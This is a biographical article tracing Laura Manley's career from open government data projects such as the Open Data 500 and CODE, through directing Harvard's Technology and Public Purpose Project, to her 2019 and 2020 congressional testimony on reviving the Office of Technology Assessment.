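# Laura Manley's career: from open government data to Harvard's Technology and Public Purpose Project and the Shorenstein Center

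## Education and work on open government data before Harvard

Laura Manley is a policy researcher and administrator who has run Harvard Kennedy School's Shorenstein Center, a research center on media, politics and public policy, since September 2021. She was previously the first director of the Technology and Public Purpose (TAPP) Project at the school's Belfer Center. Before Harvard, she worked to get governments to publish data that businesses and citizens could use.

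| Dates | Post | Organization |
|---|---|---|
| Early career, undated | Leader | A mental health advocacy and awareness organization |
| By April 2014 | Project manager, Open Data 500 | The GovLab, New York University |
| 2014 to 2018 | Open data consultant | World Bank |
| January 2015 to 2018 | Co-founder, partnerships and programs | Center for Open Data Enterprise (CODE), Washington |
| Undated | Consultant | United Nations Department of Economic and Social Affairs |
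| 2018 to August 2021 | First director, TAPP | Belfer Center, Harvard Kennedy School |
| From 7 September 2021 | Executive director | Shorenstein Center, Harvard Kennedy School |

Some of these dates are uncertain. The years of her World Bank work and the end of her time at CODE come only from Coursalytics' *Laura Manley*, a profile on a site that lists executive courses. The same profile lists her as managing the Open Data 500 from 2012, but work on that study began only in fall 2013.

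### Education and first posts

Manley earned a bachelor's degree in business administration from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and a master's from New York University's Wagner school of public service. The Shorenstein Center's current *Laura Manley* page lists the master's as a degree in public policy, while the *Laura Manley* page from Harvard's Division of Continuing Education lists it as one in public administration.

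Public administration is much better supported as the subject of Manley's master's degree. In March 2014, Wagner and the GovLab, a New York University research group that studies how technology can change government, hosted a meeting with the US transportation secretary. The attendance list in The GovLab's *The Governance Lab Hosts Civic Innovation Roundtable with US Secretary of Transportation* (2014) describes Manley as a candidate for a master's in public administration, in the public and nonprofit management and policy program. A World Bank biography from her years at CODE gives the same degree. The word "policy" in the program's name may have caused the confusion. The list also shows that she was still a student a month before the Open Data 500 launched with her as project manager.

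Manley's first job was leading a mental health advocacy and awareness organization, according to Yan's 2021 Harvard Crimson article, *Kennedy School’s Shorenstein Center Names Laura Manley as New Executive Director*. An older version of the Shorenstein Center's *Laura Manley* page, from about the same time, says she spent "years" in that work. Neither account names the organization or dates the job.

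According to Coursalytics, Manley also held a Vittana fellowship at the charity Opportunity International in 2011 and 2012, and directed research and education on social entrepreneurship at NYU's Stern business school in 2013 and 2014. Neither post appears in her Harvard or World Bank biographies, and both remain unconfirmed.

### What open government data is

Open government data is data that public bodies collect and publish for anyone to use without restriction. A lot of US federal data was public in principle but sat in old computer systems where outsiders struggled to find or use it. In May 2013, President Obama signed an executive order that required agencies to release most of their data promptly and in formats that are easy to analyze, according to The GovLab's (2014) account of its own work under the policy.

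The Climate Corporation, a crop insurer, shows what a company can build on such data. Erie Meyer, a White House adviser, presented the case in April 2014, as Korte reported in *Event Recap*. The company used 50 years of weather data from six federal agencies to model the risk of drought and flood. Its models became precise enough for it to pay claims automatically. Fast payment matters for a crop like blueberries, because farmers have only a few days to plant and need the money to buy new plants in time. Monsanto bought the company for about $1.1 billion, according to The State of Open Data's *Private Sector*. That price includes the value of the company's own modeling, so it doesn't measure what the weather records alone were worth.

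### The Open Data 500

The consultancy McKinsey had estimated that open data could generate $3 trillion to $5 trillion a year worldwide, but researchers knew little about which companies used government data or how. The GovLab set out to find 500 such companies in the United States. Joel Gurin, a former Consumer Reports executive and federal communications official, directed the study, and the Knight Foundation paid for it.

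The GovLab announced the project in September 2013. In December it published a working list of 500 candidates, with detailed profiles of 50 companies among the first to answer its survey, as Gurin wrote in The GovLab's *Open Data 500* (2013). Two White House technology officials promoted the list the same week in the White House's *Open Data in Action* (2013). The full website launched on 8 April 2014.

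To qualify for the Open Data 500, a company needed a base or major presence in the United States, revenue from its own products or services, and open government data as a critical resource. Nonprofits could qualify if they earned most of their income from sales rather than donations. The questionnaire defined "critical" data as data whose loss would force the company to close a line of business, shut down completely or replace the data in some way. Skypack's *A data dictionary of the Open Data 500 data*, an outside analyst's guide to the study's files, reproduces the wording. The third option makes the definition broad, since almost any company that relies on a dataset would have to replace it if it were lost.

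To find companies, the team emailed more than 3,000 contacts of the GovLab and more than 2,000 from Gurin's website, took recommendations from experts, and searched existing directories and lists of firms known to use Data.gov, the federal data portal. Gurin wrote in a post that appears in The Living Library's *The Open Data 500* that 190 companies had answered the survey by the launch. The team relied on public information for the others.

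This method favors companies within reach of the GovLab's network. In its description of the study, which Baselight's *Open Data 500 Companies* reposts, the GovLab cautions that the list is neither a ranking nor a random sample. The number 500 had no statistical basis either. One team member told the Skypack guide's analyst that it was a big number the team had set itself as a challenge. Another said it was a guess at how many companies Gurin's contacts would bring in.

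The study could map connections between companies and the agencies whose data they used. In *Launching the Open Data 500*, the slides for the launch event, Gurin (2014) reported that the companies drew on more than 30 federal departments, offices and agencies and fell into 15 categories. They included established firms as well as start-ups, and many were far from Silicon Valley. The Department of Commerce, which houses the Census Bureau and the main weather and ocean agency, supplied data to more of the companies than any other department. The companies' experience of government data ranged from excellent to frustrating. The study did not estimate the economic value of open data. Gurin's stated aim was to gather information that would eventually help someone calculate that value, and a sample like this could hardly have supported more.

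Gurin's slides are also the best contemporary evidence of Manley's role. They list a team of ten, with Gurin as project director and Manley as project manager, followed by a developer, a designer, an outreach manager and three research assistants. Her title suggests that she ran the work day to day under Gurin, though the slides don't include job descriptions. According to her later World Bank biography, she "co-developed and launched" the study. According to Gurin's biography at the IBM Center for The Business of Government, he conceived it and led the team. Both can be true, but the original idea was apparently his.

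The GovLab later coordinated versions of the study in Australia, Italy, Korea and Mexico, according to The GovLab's *Open Data 500 Global Network*.

### CODE and its roundtables

The survey found that most agencies did not know who used their data, apart from their largest customers, and that most companies had nobody in government to ask for a better format. So the GovLab also announced a series of Open Data Roundtables at the April 2014 launch, with Commerce as the first department to sign up (The GovLab, *Launching the Open Data 500*, 2014).

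The first took place on 18 June 2014, with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as co-host. More than 20 Commerce officials and staff spent the day with 25 outside representatives, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Putting Government Data to Work* (2014). After presentations from the department's bureaus, participants split into groups to discuss particular kinds of data, such as weather records and maps. In the afternoon they formed new groups to discuss problems that all the bureaus shared, including how to inventory their data and how users could report faults. The GovLab then used the notes to write a public report with recommendations.

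On 14 July, 26 days after the meeting, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker announced that the department would hire its first chief data officer and set up an advisory council of data users. In The GovLab's *Realizing the Potential of Open Government Data* (2014), Gurin called this an "immediate impact" of the meeting but acknowledged that many factors went into the decisions. Pritzker said the companies' input had "confirmed the need" for changes, which is probably about right, since a department rarely creates a senior post in under a month.

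In January 2015 the Open Data 500 team moved the roundtables into its own nonprofit, the Center for Open Data Enterprise (CODE), and Gurin became its president. In its own history, which the database LittleSis copies, CODE calls him the founder and lists Manley, by then at Harvard, among its advisers. But the World Bank biography and an Occidental College notice about a talk she gave in November 2016 both call her a co-founder. Both date from her time at CODE, so the title did not originate in a later biography.

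CODE's first roundtables dealt with narrower questions than the one at Commerce. In March 2015, CODE brought users together with the Department of Transportation to discuss data on surface transportation safety. The department's chief information officer confirmed the event that July in *Roundtable helps DOT improve transportation safety data* (McKinney, 2015), which announced CODE's report on it. Other meetings involved the Treasury and the Department of Labor. In HuffPost (2016), CODE listed three results from that year. One was an agency action, a new Transportation initiative to study crash-related injuries. The other two were advice: feedback on the Treasury's federal spending website and recommendations on Labor data for job-seekers.

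From March to June 2016, CODE and the White House science office ran four more roundtables, this time on problems that cut across agencies: privacy, data quality, research data, and work with the private sector. The roundtables drew 290 experts, and CODE published the recommendations with 21 case studies, as it reported in a second HuffPost article (2016). Microsoft and the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton supported the work.

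The privacy meeting addressed the problem that detailed records about individuals are often both the most useful to researchers and the riskiest to release. On data quality, FedScoop's *Federal open data needs better feedback channels* reported participants' complaint that Data.gov had heavy traffic but received very little feedback through the "report a problem" buttons on its pages. They wanted better feedback channels and wanted agencies to get data right when they collect it, which costs less than fixing it afterwards. CODE continued to hold roundtables after the Obama administration, including one on using data as a strategic asset that it co-hosted with the Trump White House's budget office.

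Manley's own role in this work is harder to establish. The World Bank described her as leading CODE's partnerships and programs. According to her NYU Wagner biography, which Coursalytics reproduces, she oversaw the roundtables with the White House science office, presumably the 2016 series, and the Open Data Impact Map, a worldwide catalog of uses of government data that came to include more than 1,100 companies. Her later Harvard biographies add that at CODE she worked with over a dozen federal agencies and eight national governments, which they do not name. CODE's articles and the Transportation bulletin confirm that the roundtables happened, but they do not mention her.

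### The Open Data for Business Tool

*Open Data for Business (OD4B) Tool* (Manley, Ariss and Gurin, 2015) documents Manley's work with the World Bank. It sets out a method for learning how companies in a given country use government data, what data they would like to have, and what obstacles they face. Audrey Ariss had been a research assistant on the Open Data 500. Harvard calls Manley the tool's lead author, and the December 2015 draft supports that fairly well, since it lists Manley first among three primary authors and credits three other people with leading the World Bank team.

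The bank already had a broader test, the Open Data Readiness Assessment, which covered eight aspects of a national data program, including senior leadership, law and funding. Other organizations published indexes of how much data each government released. Manley and her colleagues argued that no one had made an equivalent effort to study business demand for the data. Their procedure has eight steps and takes about seven to eight weeks.

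| Phase | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | 1. Agree on priorities with a local partner. 2. Research the economy and the available data. 3. Choose companies to invite. | 4 to 6 weeks |
| Data collection | 4. Consult the local partner again. 5. Interview companies. 6. Hold a roundtable. | 5 to 7 days in the country |
| Findings | 7. Score the questionnaires. 8. Write the report and follow up. | 2 to 3 days for scoring; the report varies |

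The local partner can be a World Bank office, a chamber of commerce or a ministry. The project leader interviews at least ten companies, choosing people who make decisions and understand how their firm uses data. The roundtable then brings in 15 to 30 others for two or three hours. Companies already interviewed do not attend, so that none is counted twice. Every participant fills in the same questionnaire at the end.

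The questions cover four areas. The first is capability, or whether firms know what data exists and have the skills, equipment and money to use it. The second is which data they value most and what they do with it. The third is barriers, such as cost, poor quality or legal limits. The fourth is engagement, or how companies ask the government for data and whether they get an answer.

According to the draft, the results depend on who takes part and may not represent a country's businesses. Its short-term measures of success are modest: the number of participants, whether the team identified the three most valuable types of data and the three worst barriers, and whether the process produced an action plan. The local partner was responsible for tracking whether companies went on to use more data or governments changed any rules.

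The World Bank tried early versions in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, India and Serbia, and Manley reported on these pilots in its *Open Data for Business Tool*. Companies of all sizes wanted maps and satellite data, the large ones to improve operations such as shipping routes and the small ones to build new products. They were also very interested in national business registries. Many governments could not yet supply data in real time, and some had no public inventory of their data, so companies could not find what already existed. Many smaller firms lacked the technical means to use open data even when they had it.

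Jamaica is the clearest example of the finished method in use. The Government of Jamaica's *Open Data for Business Tool Report* covers data from Kingston in May 2016. On a scale of 1 to 5, companies averaged 3.3 for data skills and 2.8 for awareness of what data the government had. They rated the government's response to data requests at only 2.17. They most often requested the business register, population data and economic statistics. But the sample was 22 participants, mostly established finance and technology companies, and only two gave interviews, although the method calls for ten. The report describes its findings as preliminary and says more interviews will follow.

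In 2026 the World Bank still offered its *Readiness Assessment Tool* on its toolkit page.

### Consulting for the World Bank and the United Nations

The tool was part of Manley's wider consulting work. In her article on the pilots, she identified herself as an open data and technology consultant. According to the World Bank's biography, she advised governments of low- and middle-income countries on their open data policies. Harvard later listed her title as senior consultant.

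Her United Nations work is much less well documented. Harvard lists her as a senior consultant to the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs. The older World Bank biography credits her with more than a decade of strategic planning for organizations including that department, the UN human rights office, UNICEF and the MasterCard Foundation, but gives no dates or projects. If the decade is accurate, much of this work came before her master's degree and her first involvement with open data.

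That order would fit what she told students at Occidental College in 2016, when she said she was more passionate about development than about data, and that data was usually the "missing piece" in development work. She gave the example of a farmer in Ghana who used to listen to the radio every day for hints about the weather and the markets. He could plan his crops better once he had Farmerline, a service that sends such information to mobile phones.

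## Founding and directing the Technology and Public Purpose Project, 2018 to 2021

### Ash Carter's plan

Manley's post at Harvard grew out of a plan by Ash Carter, a physicist who was US defense secretary from 2015 to 2017. In March 2017 Harvard Kennedy School named Carter director of its Belfer Center, and he also took up a new professorship in technology and global affairs. In the Belfer Center's announcement, *Former Secretary of Defense Ash Carter to Lead New Technology and Global Affairs Effort*, he said he wanted to explore "how innovation can advance the public good." The Technology and Public Purpose Project (TAPP) followed in 2018.

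Carter explained his reasons that August in a lecture to the Aspen Strategy Group, a foreign policy forum. In *Shaping Disruptive Technological Change for Public Good*, Carter (2018) said that the physicists who trained him came from the generation that built the atomic bomb. They were proud of the weapon but felt responsible for the danger it created, so they later worked on arms control and reactor safety. He thought digital companies lacked that habit because their culture came out of the 1960s counterculture and distrusted government. His account of the industry is sweeping, and he admitted that he did not really understand the industry's outlook.

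His historical model was the move from farms to factories. He argued that it left most people better off only because reformers also brought in child labor laws, compulsory schooling, public health boards and antitrust law. Those reforms took decades, and he doubted that the current pace of change would allow that much time.

Carter preferred "public purpose" to "public policy" because "public policy" suggests action by government alone. Most of the important technology now comes from private companies, so he wanted engineers and executives to share the work. TAPP later defined public purpose through the values of privacy, safety and security, transparency and accountability, and inclusion.

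According to the Belfer Center's *Technology and Public Purpose*, the project was based on three beliefs. The first was that technology will keep advancing, but its benefits will not reach everyone automatically. The second was that solving the problems technology causes takes both government regulation and self-governance by the industry. The third was that the next generation of technology and policy leaders will have to do much of the work.

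Carter's main example of the need for both regulation and self-regulation was Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 testimony to Congress about Facebook. Nearly everyone at the hearings seemed to accept that the company needed some mix of the two, he said, but members of Congress were too poorly prepared to work out what the mix should be. He suggested offering a choice of social media channels, each with a different algorithm. One might select posts by popularity and another might rely on professional journalists, while a public commission would write some rules for all of them. When engineers told him that nobody could trace how an AI system reached its decisions, he replied that they should redesign it if they wanted anyone to adopt it.

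### Manley's appointment and role

Manley was director by August 2018, when the printed version of Carter's lecture listed her name and email address as TAPP's contact. That winter, in *From the Director* in the center's newsletter, Carter welcomed her as "inaugural Director" among other new arrivals. He did not say why she was chosen, and no other announcement from the period explains it.

Carter, the faculty director, supplied the founding idea, hosted meetings and presented the project's award. Manley ran the small team that carried out the research and programs. The Belfer Center's annual report (2021) listed Amritha Jayanti as associate director, along with a project manager and two research assistants. In a profile for TheBridge, a network for people in technology and politics, Manley described a working week of team meetings, policy briefings, and conversations with experts and students.

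In December 2018 she was still a consultant to the World Bank and the United Nations, and she was teaching data courses at New York University, Columbia and Harvard's extension school. These details come from Digital.gov's *Emerging Technology Leadership Series* (2018), which announced an online talk she gave for federal employees on 18 December.

The General Services Administration, which provides shared services to federal agencies, ran the monthly series to bring in outside experts on new technology. Manley discussed how agencies could understand and manage the risks of promising technologies with Justin Herman, who led the agency's emerging technology office, and viewers then asked questions. The announcement quoted TAPP's founding statement, which warns of "unforeseen destructive consequences" if society does not actively manage the risks. Digital.gov later posted a video, according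 to its *Latest content by Laura Manley* page.

### The technology factsheets

Each factsheet gave policymakers and their staffs a short introduction to one technology. The first on machine learning came out in June 2019, and one on AI followed in January 2020. In 2021 TAPP added factsheets on battery technology, vaccine platforms and differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics without revealing individuals' data. Researchers wrote the AI and machine learning factsheets, and Belfer Center staff edited them.

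For example, *Artificial Intelligence* (Santus, Christin and Jayaram, 2020) defined AI as the use of machines, especially computer programs, for tasks that typically require human intelligence. It distinguished narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, from artificial general intelligence, which could move between fields, and described all existing applications as narrow. It also explained the main technical approaches, such as machine learning, in which a program builds a model from data instead of following rules written by a programmer.

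They argued that a single agency would struggle to regulate AI because AI has so many uses. The rules depended on the application, with transportation agencies dealing with self-driving cars and health privacy law covering medical diagnosis. Courts had already applied ordinary product liability law to injuries involving robots.

A 2012 Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons was one of the few American rules written specifically for AI. Santus and colleagues described it as stressing "appropriate human judgement" over the use of force. Carter had told his Aspen audience that it required a human being to make the decision in every case. Their factsheet is closer to the directive's wording, which doesn't specify how much judgment is appropriate.

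The paper then listed eight areas of public concern: autonomy, transparency, bias, privacy, security, jobs, false information, and the concentration of data in a few companies. One of its examples was a program that screens résumés. If its training data reflect past discrimination, the program may consistently choose men over women. If it uses deep learning, even its designers may be unable to explain why it rejected an applicant.

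An appendix turned these concerns into questions a regulator could ask. For the résumé program, the questions would include where the training data came from, whether a person can override a decision, and whether anyone has checked for discrimination against protected groups. Santus and colleagues did not say which answers would be acceptable. A congressional aide could use the factsheet to prepare questions for a company, but would need much more to draft a standard.

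The factsheet had only one paragraph on long-term risk. In it, they raised the "alignment problem", or how to make AI systems share humanity's values and goals, and asked whether anyone should build AI that surpasses human intelligence at all. They called such AI conjecture and said it might never happen. Parts of the factsheet soon became outdated, including the claim that every AI application was narrow. The Belfer Center's *Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning* (2023) updated it and combined it with the machine learning factsheet.

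### The fellowships

TAPP had resident and non-resident fellows. The residents were mostly practitioners who came to Harvard for about ten months to work on a project of their own. The first group finished in May 2021 with a weeklong showcase of its research, according to the Belfer Center's *Technology and Public Purpose Fellowship Recap*. The topics included surveillance, the governance of health data, and scientific expertise in government. This group was probably the seven new fellows Carter mentioned in an October 2020 interview, the Harvard Gazette's *Bending technology toward the light*.

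The second group had six fellows. The Belfer Center's *Announcing 2021-2022 Class of TAPP Fellows* gives the total as seven but names only six, and the annual report also gives the total as six. They included Leisel Bogan, a former technology adviser in Senator Mark Warner's office; Afsaneh Rigot, a human rights researcher; and Livio Valenti, who had co-founded a vaccine company. Manley left at about the time they arrived.

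Non-resident fellows kept their jobs while contributing to TAPP's research and programs. TAPP had eight in the 2020–21 academic year, according to the Belfer Center's *Senior Tech Leaders Join Harvard Kennedy School's Technology and Public Purpose Project*, and 12 by the time of the 2021 annual report. Many had worked on technology in the Obama administration, including DJ Patil, the first US chief data scientist, and Nick Sinai, who co-wrote the 2013 executive order on open data, the policy behind much of Manley's earlier work.

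### The working group and the tools for investors

The Boston Tech Hub Faculty Working Group brought together Harvard and MIT professors, in fields from engineering to law and medicine, to discuss one problem a month. Carter hosted it with Frank Doyle, the dean of Harvard's engineering school. According to the Belfer Center's *Boston Tech Hub Faculty Working Group Brief* (2019), participants received a paper beforehand with background, open disputes and discussion questions. In 2021 the group met eight times, on subjects from social media algorithms to mRNA medicine.

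Its session on 19 February 2019 was about whether venture capitalists bear any responsibility for how the young companies they invest in affect society. According to the Belfer Center's *Does Venture Capital Have a Public Purpose Responsibility for Tech Startups?*, participants kept returning to the pressure for growth. Investors have promised high returns to pension funds and endowments, so they push start-ups to expand before anyone has thought through the harms. Participants considered easing that pressure by mixing government and philanthropic money with ordinary venture capital.

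TAPP explored the question further that May in a workshop with Harvard Business School. The workshop drew more than 70 investors, entrepreneurs and technologists, according to the Belfer Center's *Reimagining Investing in Frontier Technology*.

*Responsible Investing in Tech and Venture Capital* (Winterberg, Manley and colleagues, 2020) followed in August 2020. Susan Winterberg, TAPP's first fellow, was the lead author, and Manley was the second. The paper reported that more than 70% of institutional investors considered environmental, social and governance issues when they chose investments in 2018, but that venture capital had no systematic way to do so. Venture investors often had only a few weeks to judge an unfamiliar technology and relied on people they already knew. The paper gave the example of a prank at an AI conference in 2016, in which the pranksters launched a fake company with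 a website, a party and a nonsensical technology whose initials spelled TROL(L). Five venture capital funds approached them about investing.

Winterberg and colleagues proposed several remedies:

- training and exercises to help founders and investors spot who a product might harm
- an independent body to assess new technologies for investors, covering their readiness, market and likely effects on society
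- ratings of start-ups on social and governance issues
- a confidential channel for start-up employees to report wrongdoing

The paper included sample exercises and rating scales, but only as concepts for others to build. It also suggested that managing social risks could raise investors' returns, but acknowledged that most research on what drives a company's financial performance covers publicly traded companies. Venture capital works differently, since most start-ups fail and a few large successes provide most of the profit.

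Liz Sisson, a TAPP fellow in 2020–21, turned part of this agenda into software. In *VCs are gatekeepers to capital*, she wrote that she spent the year asking how to get the most long-term value from start-ups and their investors. Her tool, the Venture Capital and Public Purpose Indicator, came out in April 2021. A start-up first answers questions about topics such as privacy, labor and corruption. It then identifies the people its product could affect and how much power they have. Finally, it gets 60 seconds to respond to three randomly chosen dilemmas, and the investor scores the results.

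The Belfer Center's *Building Startups With The Public In Mind* describes the time limit as a way to prevent scripted answers. But a quick answer is weak evidence of what founders would do when their company's money is at stake. It is unclear how many investors adopted the tool.

### The Tech Spotlight

The Tech Spotlight was an award for products, initiatives and policies that reduced the harms of technology. TAPP opened nominations in fall 2019 and received more than 200 from 18 countries. Reviewers looked for a "proven ability to reduce societal harms" and protect public purpose values, according to the Belfer Center's *TAPP "Spotlight" Will Recognize Technology that Protects Society* (2019). In October 2020 TAPP honored three recipients and 12 runners-up at an online ceremony. A second round ended with a ceremony on 20 May 2021.

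| Ceremony | Recipient | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | AI Model Cards, Google | Describe what a machine learning model can do and where it falls short |
| October 2020 | Spotlight, Thorn | Helps police find child victims of sex trafficking through online data |
| October 2020 | Stem cell trial guide, International Society for Stem Cell Research | Helps doctors and review boards judge a trial's science and safety |
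| May 2021 | Disclosure Avoidance System, US Census Bureau | Protects the privacy of people who answered the 2020 census |
| May 2021 | Community Control Over Police Surveillance, American Civil Liberties Union | Gives residents and local officials more say over police technology |
| May 2021 | Project Galileo, Cloudflare | Defends civil society groups against cyberattacks |

Carter told the Gazette he liked the first three because Google had made mistakes but was trying to regulate itself, Thorn was tackling one of the internet's worst consequences, and the stem cell researchers had written their own guidance without waiting for government.

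The center called the first-round reviewers independent, but many had ties to the project or to Harvard. The Belfer Center's *Tech Spotlight 2020* lists 21 reviewers and a selection committee of 12. Carter sat on the committee with Patil and Sinai, both TAPP fellows, and Nancy Gibbs, director of the Shorenstein Center, where Manley went to work a year later. One reviewer was a policy adviser at Google, though it is not clear who assessed Google's entry. The second round drew several hundred nominations from 14 countries, and TAPP's own team evaluated the entries, according to the Belfer Center.

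According to the Belfer Center, Thorn's chief executive said at the first ceremony that its tool had helped identify nearly 15,000 child victims in four years. That supports the choice of winner, but the work came before the award, so it isn't evidence of what the award achieved. The award's most likely benefit was publicity. Carter said applicants had told him there was nothing else like the award for technologists who worked on behalf of the public. TAPP stopped giving it after 2021, and the Belfer Center wrote on its *Tech Spotlight* site that the project "pressed pause."

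### Manley's departure and the end of TAPP

Manley left TAPP in August 2021 to run the Shorenstein Center. The same month, the two organizations launched a joint initiative on governing digital platforms. In reporting her move, Yan credited her with launching the TAPP fellowship, the factsheets and the Tech Spotlight.

The output of these programs is much better documented than their effects. The "Project Impact" section of the center's closing page for TAPP lists activities (designing resources, bringing leaders together and training people) but names no law, company policy or product that changed as a result. The factsheets and the fellowship outlasted Manley's time as director, which suggests that the center found them worth keeping. TAPP's research on Congress, the subject of Manley's two testimonies, was a more direct attempt to change a public institution.

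The center does not seem to have replaced her as director. Its 2021 annual report named no successor, and Jayanti was still associate director when she opened the project's 2023 summit. Carter died unexpectedly in 2022, and the summit's program, in the Belfer Center's *Technology and Public Purpose Summit 2023* (2023), included a video about his legacy. Five more resident fellows joined for the 2022–23 academic year, according to the Belfer Center's *Announcing the 2022-2023 Class of Technology and Public Purpose Fellows*. The center closed TAPP at some point after the summit. Its page on the project is now in the past tense but gives no date or reason for the closure.

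In September 2024 the center started a Program on Emerging Technology, Scientific Advancement, and Global Policy. Its director is Michael McQuade, a former head of research at Carnegie Mellon University. Carter's widow, Stephanie Carter, said at the launch that the program would "pick up the thread of work" from the last years of his life (Belfer Center, 2024).

Like TAPP, the new program is interested in the risks and benefits of technology, but it focuses more on relations between states. Its priorities include competition between the United States and China and international rules for AI and bioengineering. Mao and Patel reported in *Harvard Kennedy School Belfer Center Launches New Program On Technology and Public Policy* that the first six fellows were doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. TAPP had recruited mainly practitioners. The program moved closer to TAPP's approach in April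 2026, when the Belfer Center (2026) invited senior technologists from private companies to apply for a new fellowship within it.

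## Advice to Congress on science and technology expertise, 2019 and 2020

As TAPP's director, Manley testified to Congress twice about how it gets advice on science and technology. She appeared before the House science committee on 5 December 2019 and a House appropriations subcommittee on 4 March 2020. One question at both hearings was whether to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), an agency Congress had stopped funding in 1995.

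### The OTA and the debate over reviving it

Congress created the OTA in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technologies. A board of House and Senate members commissioned its studies, which set out policy options without recommending one. At its height the OTA had about 200 staff, and it produced about 750 studies in all. The Belfer Center's *Building a 21st Century Congress* credits a 1982 study with leading Congress to cut more than $60 billion from a plan to make synthetic fuel from coal. The study was probably not the only reason for the cut, but the sum was more than 2,000 times the OTA's final annual budget, so even a small share of it would have justified the agency's cost.

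The majority that closed the OTA wanted to shrink the federal government, starting with Congress itself. The OTA was an easy target because it served fewer people than the other support agencies and some members had always considered it partisan. Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA, so it could reopen the agency just by funding it.

By 2019 there were several efforts to revive the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). House appropriators proposed $6 million for it in May, and members of both parties introduced a bill to modernize it. The House committee on modernizing Congress unanimously recommended an improved version, as Carter noted in an op-ed in The Hill. Two presidential candidates, Elizabeth Warren and Andrew Yang, included the idea in their platforms, according to *Time to Reeducate Congress About Science & Tech* (Mills, 2019).

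The main alternative was the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, which had been assessing technology on a small scale since 2002. In January 2019, GAO moved that work into a new science and technology team.

### TAPP's study of Congress

TAPP published its own study in September 2019, with Mike Miesen as lead author and Manley second of five. Over about 18 months, the team consulted more than 140 people through interviews, a survey and focus groups. Participants included former members of Congress, current and former staffers, support agency leaders, lobbyists and academics.

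The team concluded that Congress receives plenty of advice but struggles to use it. One former staffer estimated that 90% of the material reaching an office was unsolicited. Manley told the Harvard Kennedy School that much of it was biased, late or not specific enough about the policy questions.

Congressional committee staff fell by 38% between 1979 and 2015. A House member could employ at most 18 permanent staff, and an office that filled all 18 positions could pay them an average of about $57,000.

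The study gives an example of what one technical employee can do. In 2016 J.C. Cannon, a former Microsoft program manager, was on a fellowship with a House committee. A lobbyist complained to him that it would be very hard to give medical devices ID numbers that would let patients learn of a defective batch. Cannon asked how the company's software worked and told the lobbyist that the change sounded like a day's work. By Cannon's account, the lobbyist got flustered and soon left.

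The study recommended a new support agency for science and technology, more technical staff in Congress, and more money for offices and committees. It also advised outside experts to write shorter, timelier briefings.

Interviews like these are good evidence of how staffers find information and what frustrates them, but much weaker evidence of how common each problem is. The staffers are anonymous, and the study does not report how many people the team surveyed or how it chose them. Many of those consulted also had a stake in the conclusions, since congressional staff would benefit from higher pay. The study also could not test whether a new agency would lead to better laws. The Belfer Center fairly described it as an overview to stimulate discussion.

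### Testimony to the House science committee, December 2019

Eddie Bernice Johnson, the committee's chair, opened the hearing by asking whether Congress should revive a modernized OTA or give the GAO the resources to fill the gap. The full exchange is in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Experts Needed* (2020).

In her written statement, *Testimony of Laura Manley*, Manley objected to a "false choice" between strengthening support agencies, such as the GAO or a new OTA, and building up Congress's own staff. She argued for doing both because Congress's needs range from quick factual questions to studies that take months, and no single agency could meet them all. She also said that congressional offices need someone who can judge between experts when they disagree.

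She recommended two long-term changes and two that Congress could start immediately:

- **Long term:** raise budgets so that offices and committees can hire more people and pay them better
- **Long term:** hire more scientists and technologists, who rarely fit a system that promotes former interns
- **Near term:** strengthen the GAO's team or revive and modernize the OTA
- **Near term:** work with universities to recruit technical graduates

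On the third point, she wrote that the OTA's old function had to return, "whether that's through GAO, a new version of OTA, or another entity."

Members asked Manley how Congress would make these changes. Representative Don Beyer, who said he could count on keeping young staffers for perhaps 18 months, asked how Congress could raise its own budgets when its members had failed to find a way. Manley said she had no special formula. This was the weakest part of her case, because she considered the reform essential but had no plan for passing it. Without better staff, she added, offices might be unable to absorb a new OTA's advice.

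Representative Conor Lamb asked for an example of a problem in constituents' lives that better advice might solve. Manley chose whether to break up the big technology companies. She said that experts disagreed about it even within Harvard, and that an independent body could set out all the options. Lamb replied that the public was nowhere near agreeing that this was a top priority. Manley had earlier named data privacy as an issue Congress had failed to act on. Better advice might not settle either issue, and TAPP's own study listed partisan gridlock among the deeper causes of Congress's trouble with technology.

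Her answers also showed that she already leaned towards recreating the OTA. Representative Sean Casten asked whether there were any nonpolitical reasons not to, and she said no. Later, "speaking only for myself personally," she said that large bureaucracies are very hard to change from within, and that the most successful start-ups she had worked with had designed their products around their users from the beginning. She thought a new OTA could do the same, alongside the GAO.

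### The objections and the alternatives

The witnesses' figures suggest that cost was not a strong reason to prefer the GAO to the OTA.

| Option | Staff | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| OTA before it closed | About 200 at its height | $25 million at closure, or about $37 million in 2019 dollars |
| GAO team in December 2019 | Just over 70 | About $15 million for staff |
| GAO team as planned | 140 | About $30 million for staff |
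| New adviser's office under the hybrid plan | Far fewer than the OTA | $5 million to $10 million |

Frank Lucas, the committee's senior Republican, had been in Congress when the OTA closed. He recalled that many in his party thought it duplicated other agencies' work and was no longer unbiased. He warned against viewing the past through "rose-colored glasses."

The charge that a revived OTA would duplicate other agencies' work is the easier one to answer. Peter Blair, a former OTA official then at the National Academies, said the other agencies had taken over only a modest part of the OTA's work in nearly 25 years. Tim Persons, the GAO's chief scientist, said the GAO and a revived OTA would both have enough work and that the GAO would coordinate with it.

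Whether the OTA was biased is harder to settle, because members judged its work by their own politics. Representative Bill Posey cited a Heritage Foundation claim that a 1984 OTA paper on missile defense had revealed sensitive information. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist, said Congress would have saved tens of billions of dollars if it had listened to the OTA's advice on the same subject.

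Persons made a strong practical case for his own team. The team was already producing one-page explainers within weeks and full assessments in 12 to 18 months, and it had started to include policy options, as the OTA had done. More than 90% of its staff had advanced degrees, and it could handle classified material.

The main doubt was about the GAO's culture. Staffers had told TAPP they thought of GAO employees as auditors and investigators. Michael McCord, who testified for the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA), said agency officials might not speak freely to someone who could later audit them. Foster added that requests from junior members tended to fall to the bottom of the GAO's list.

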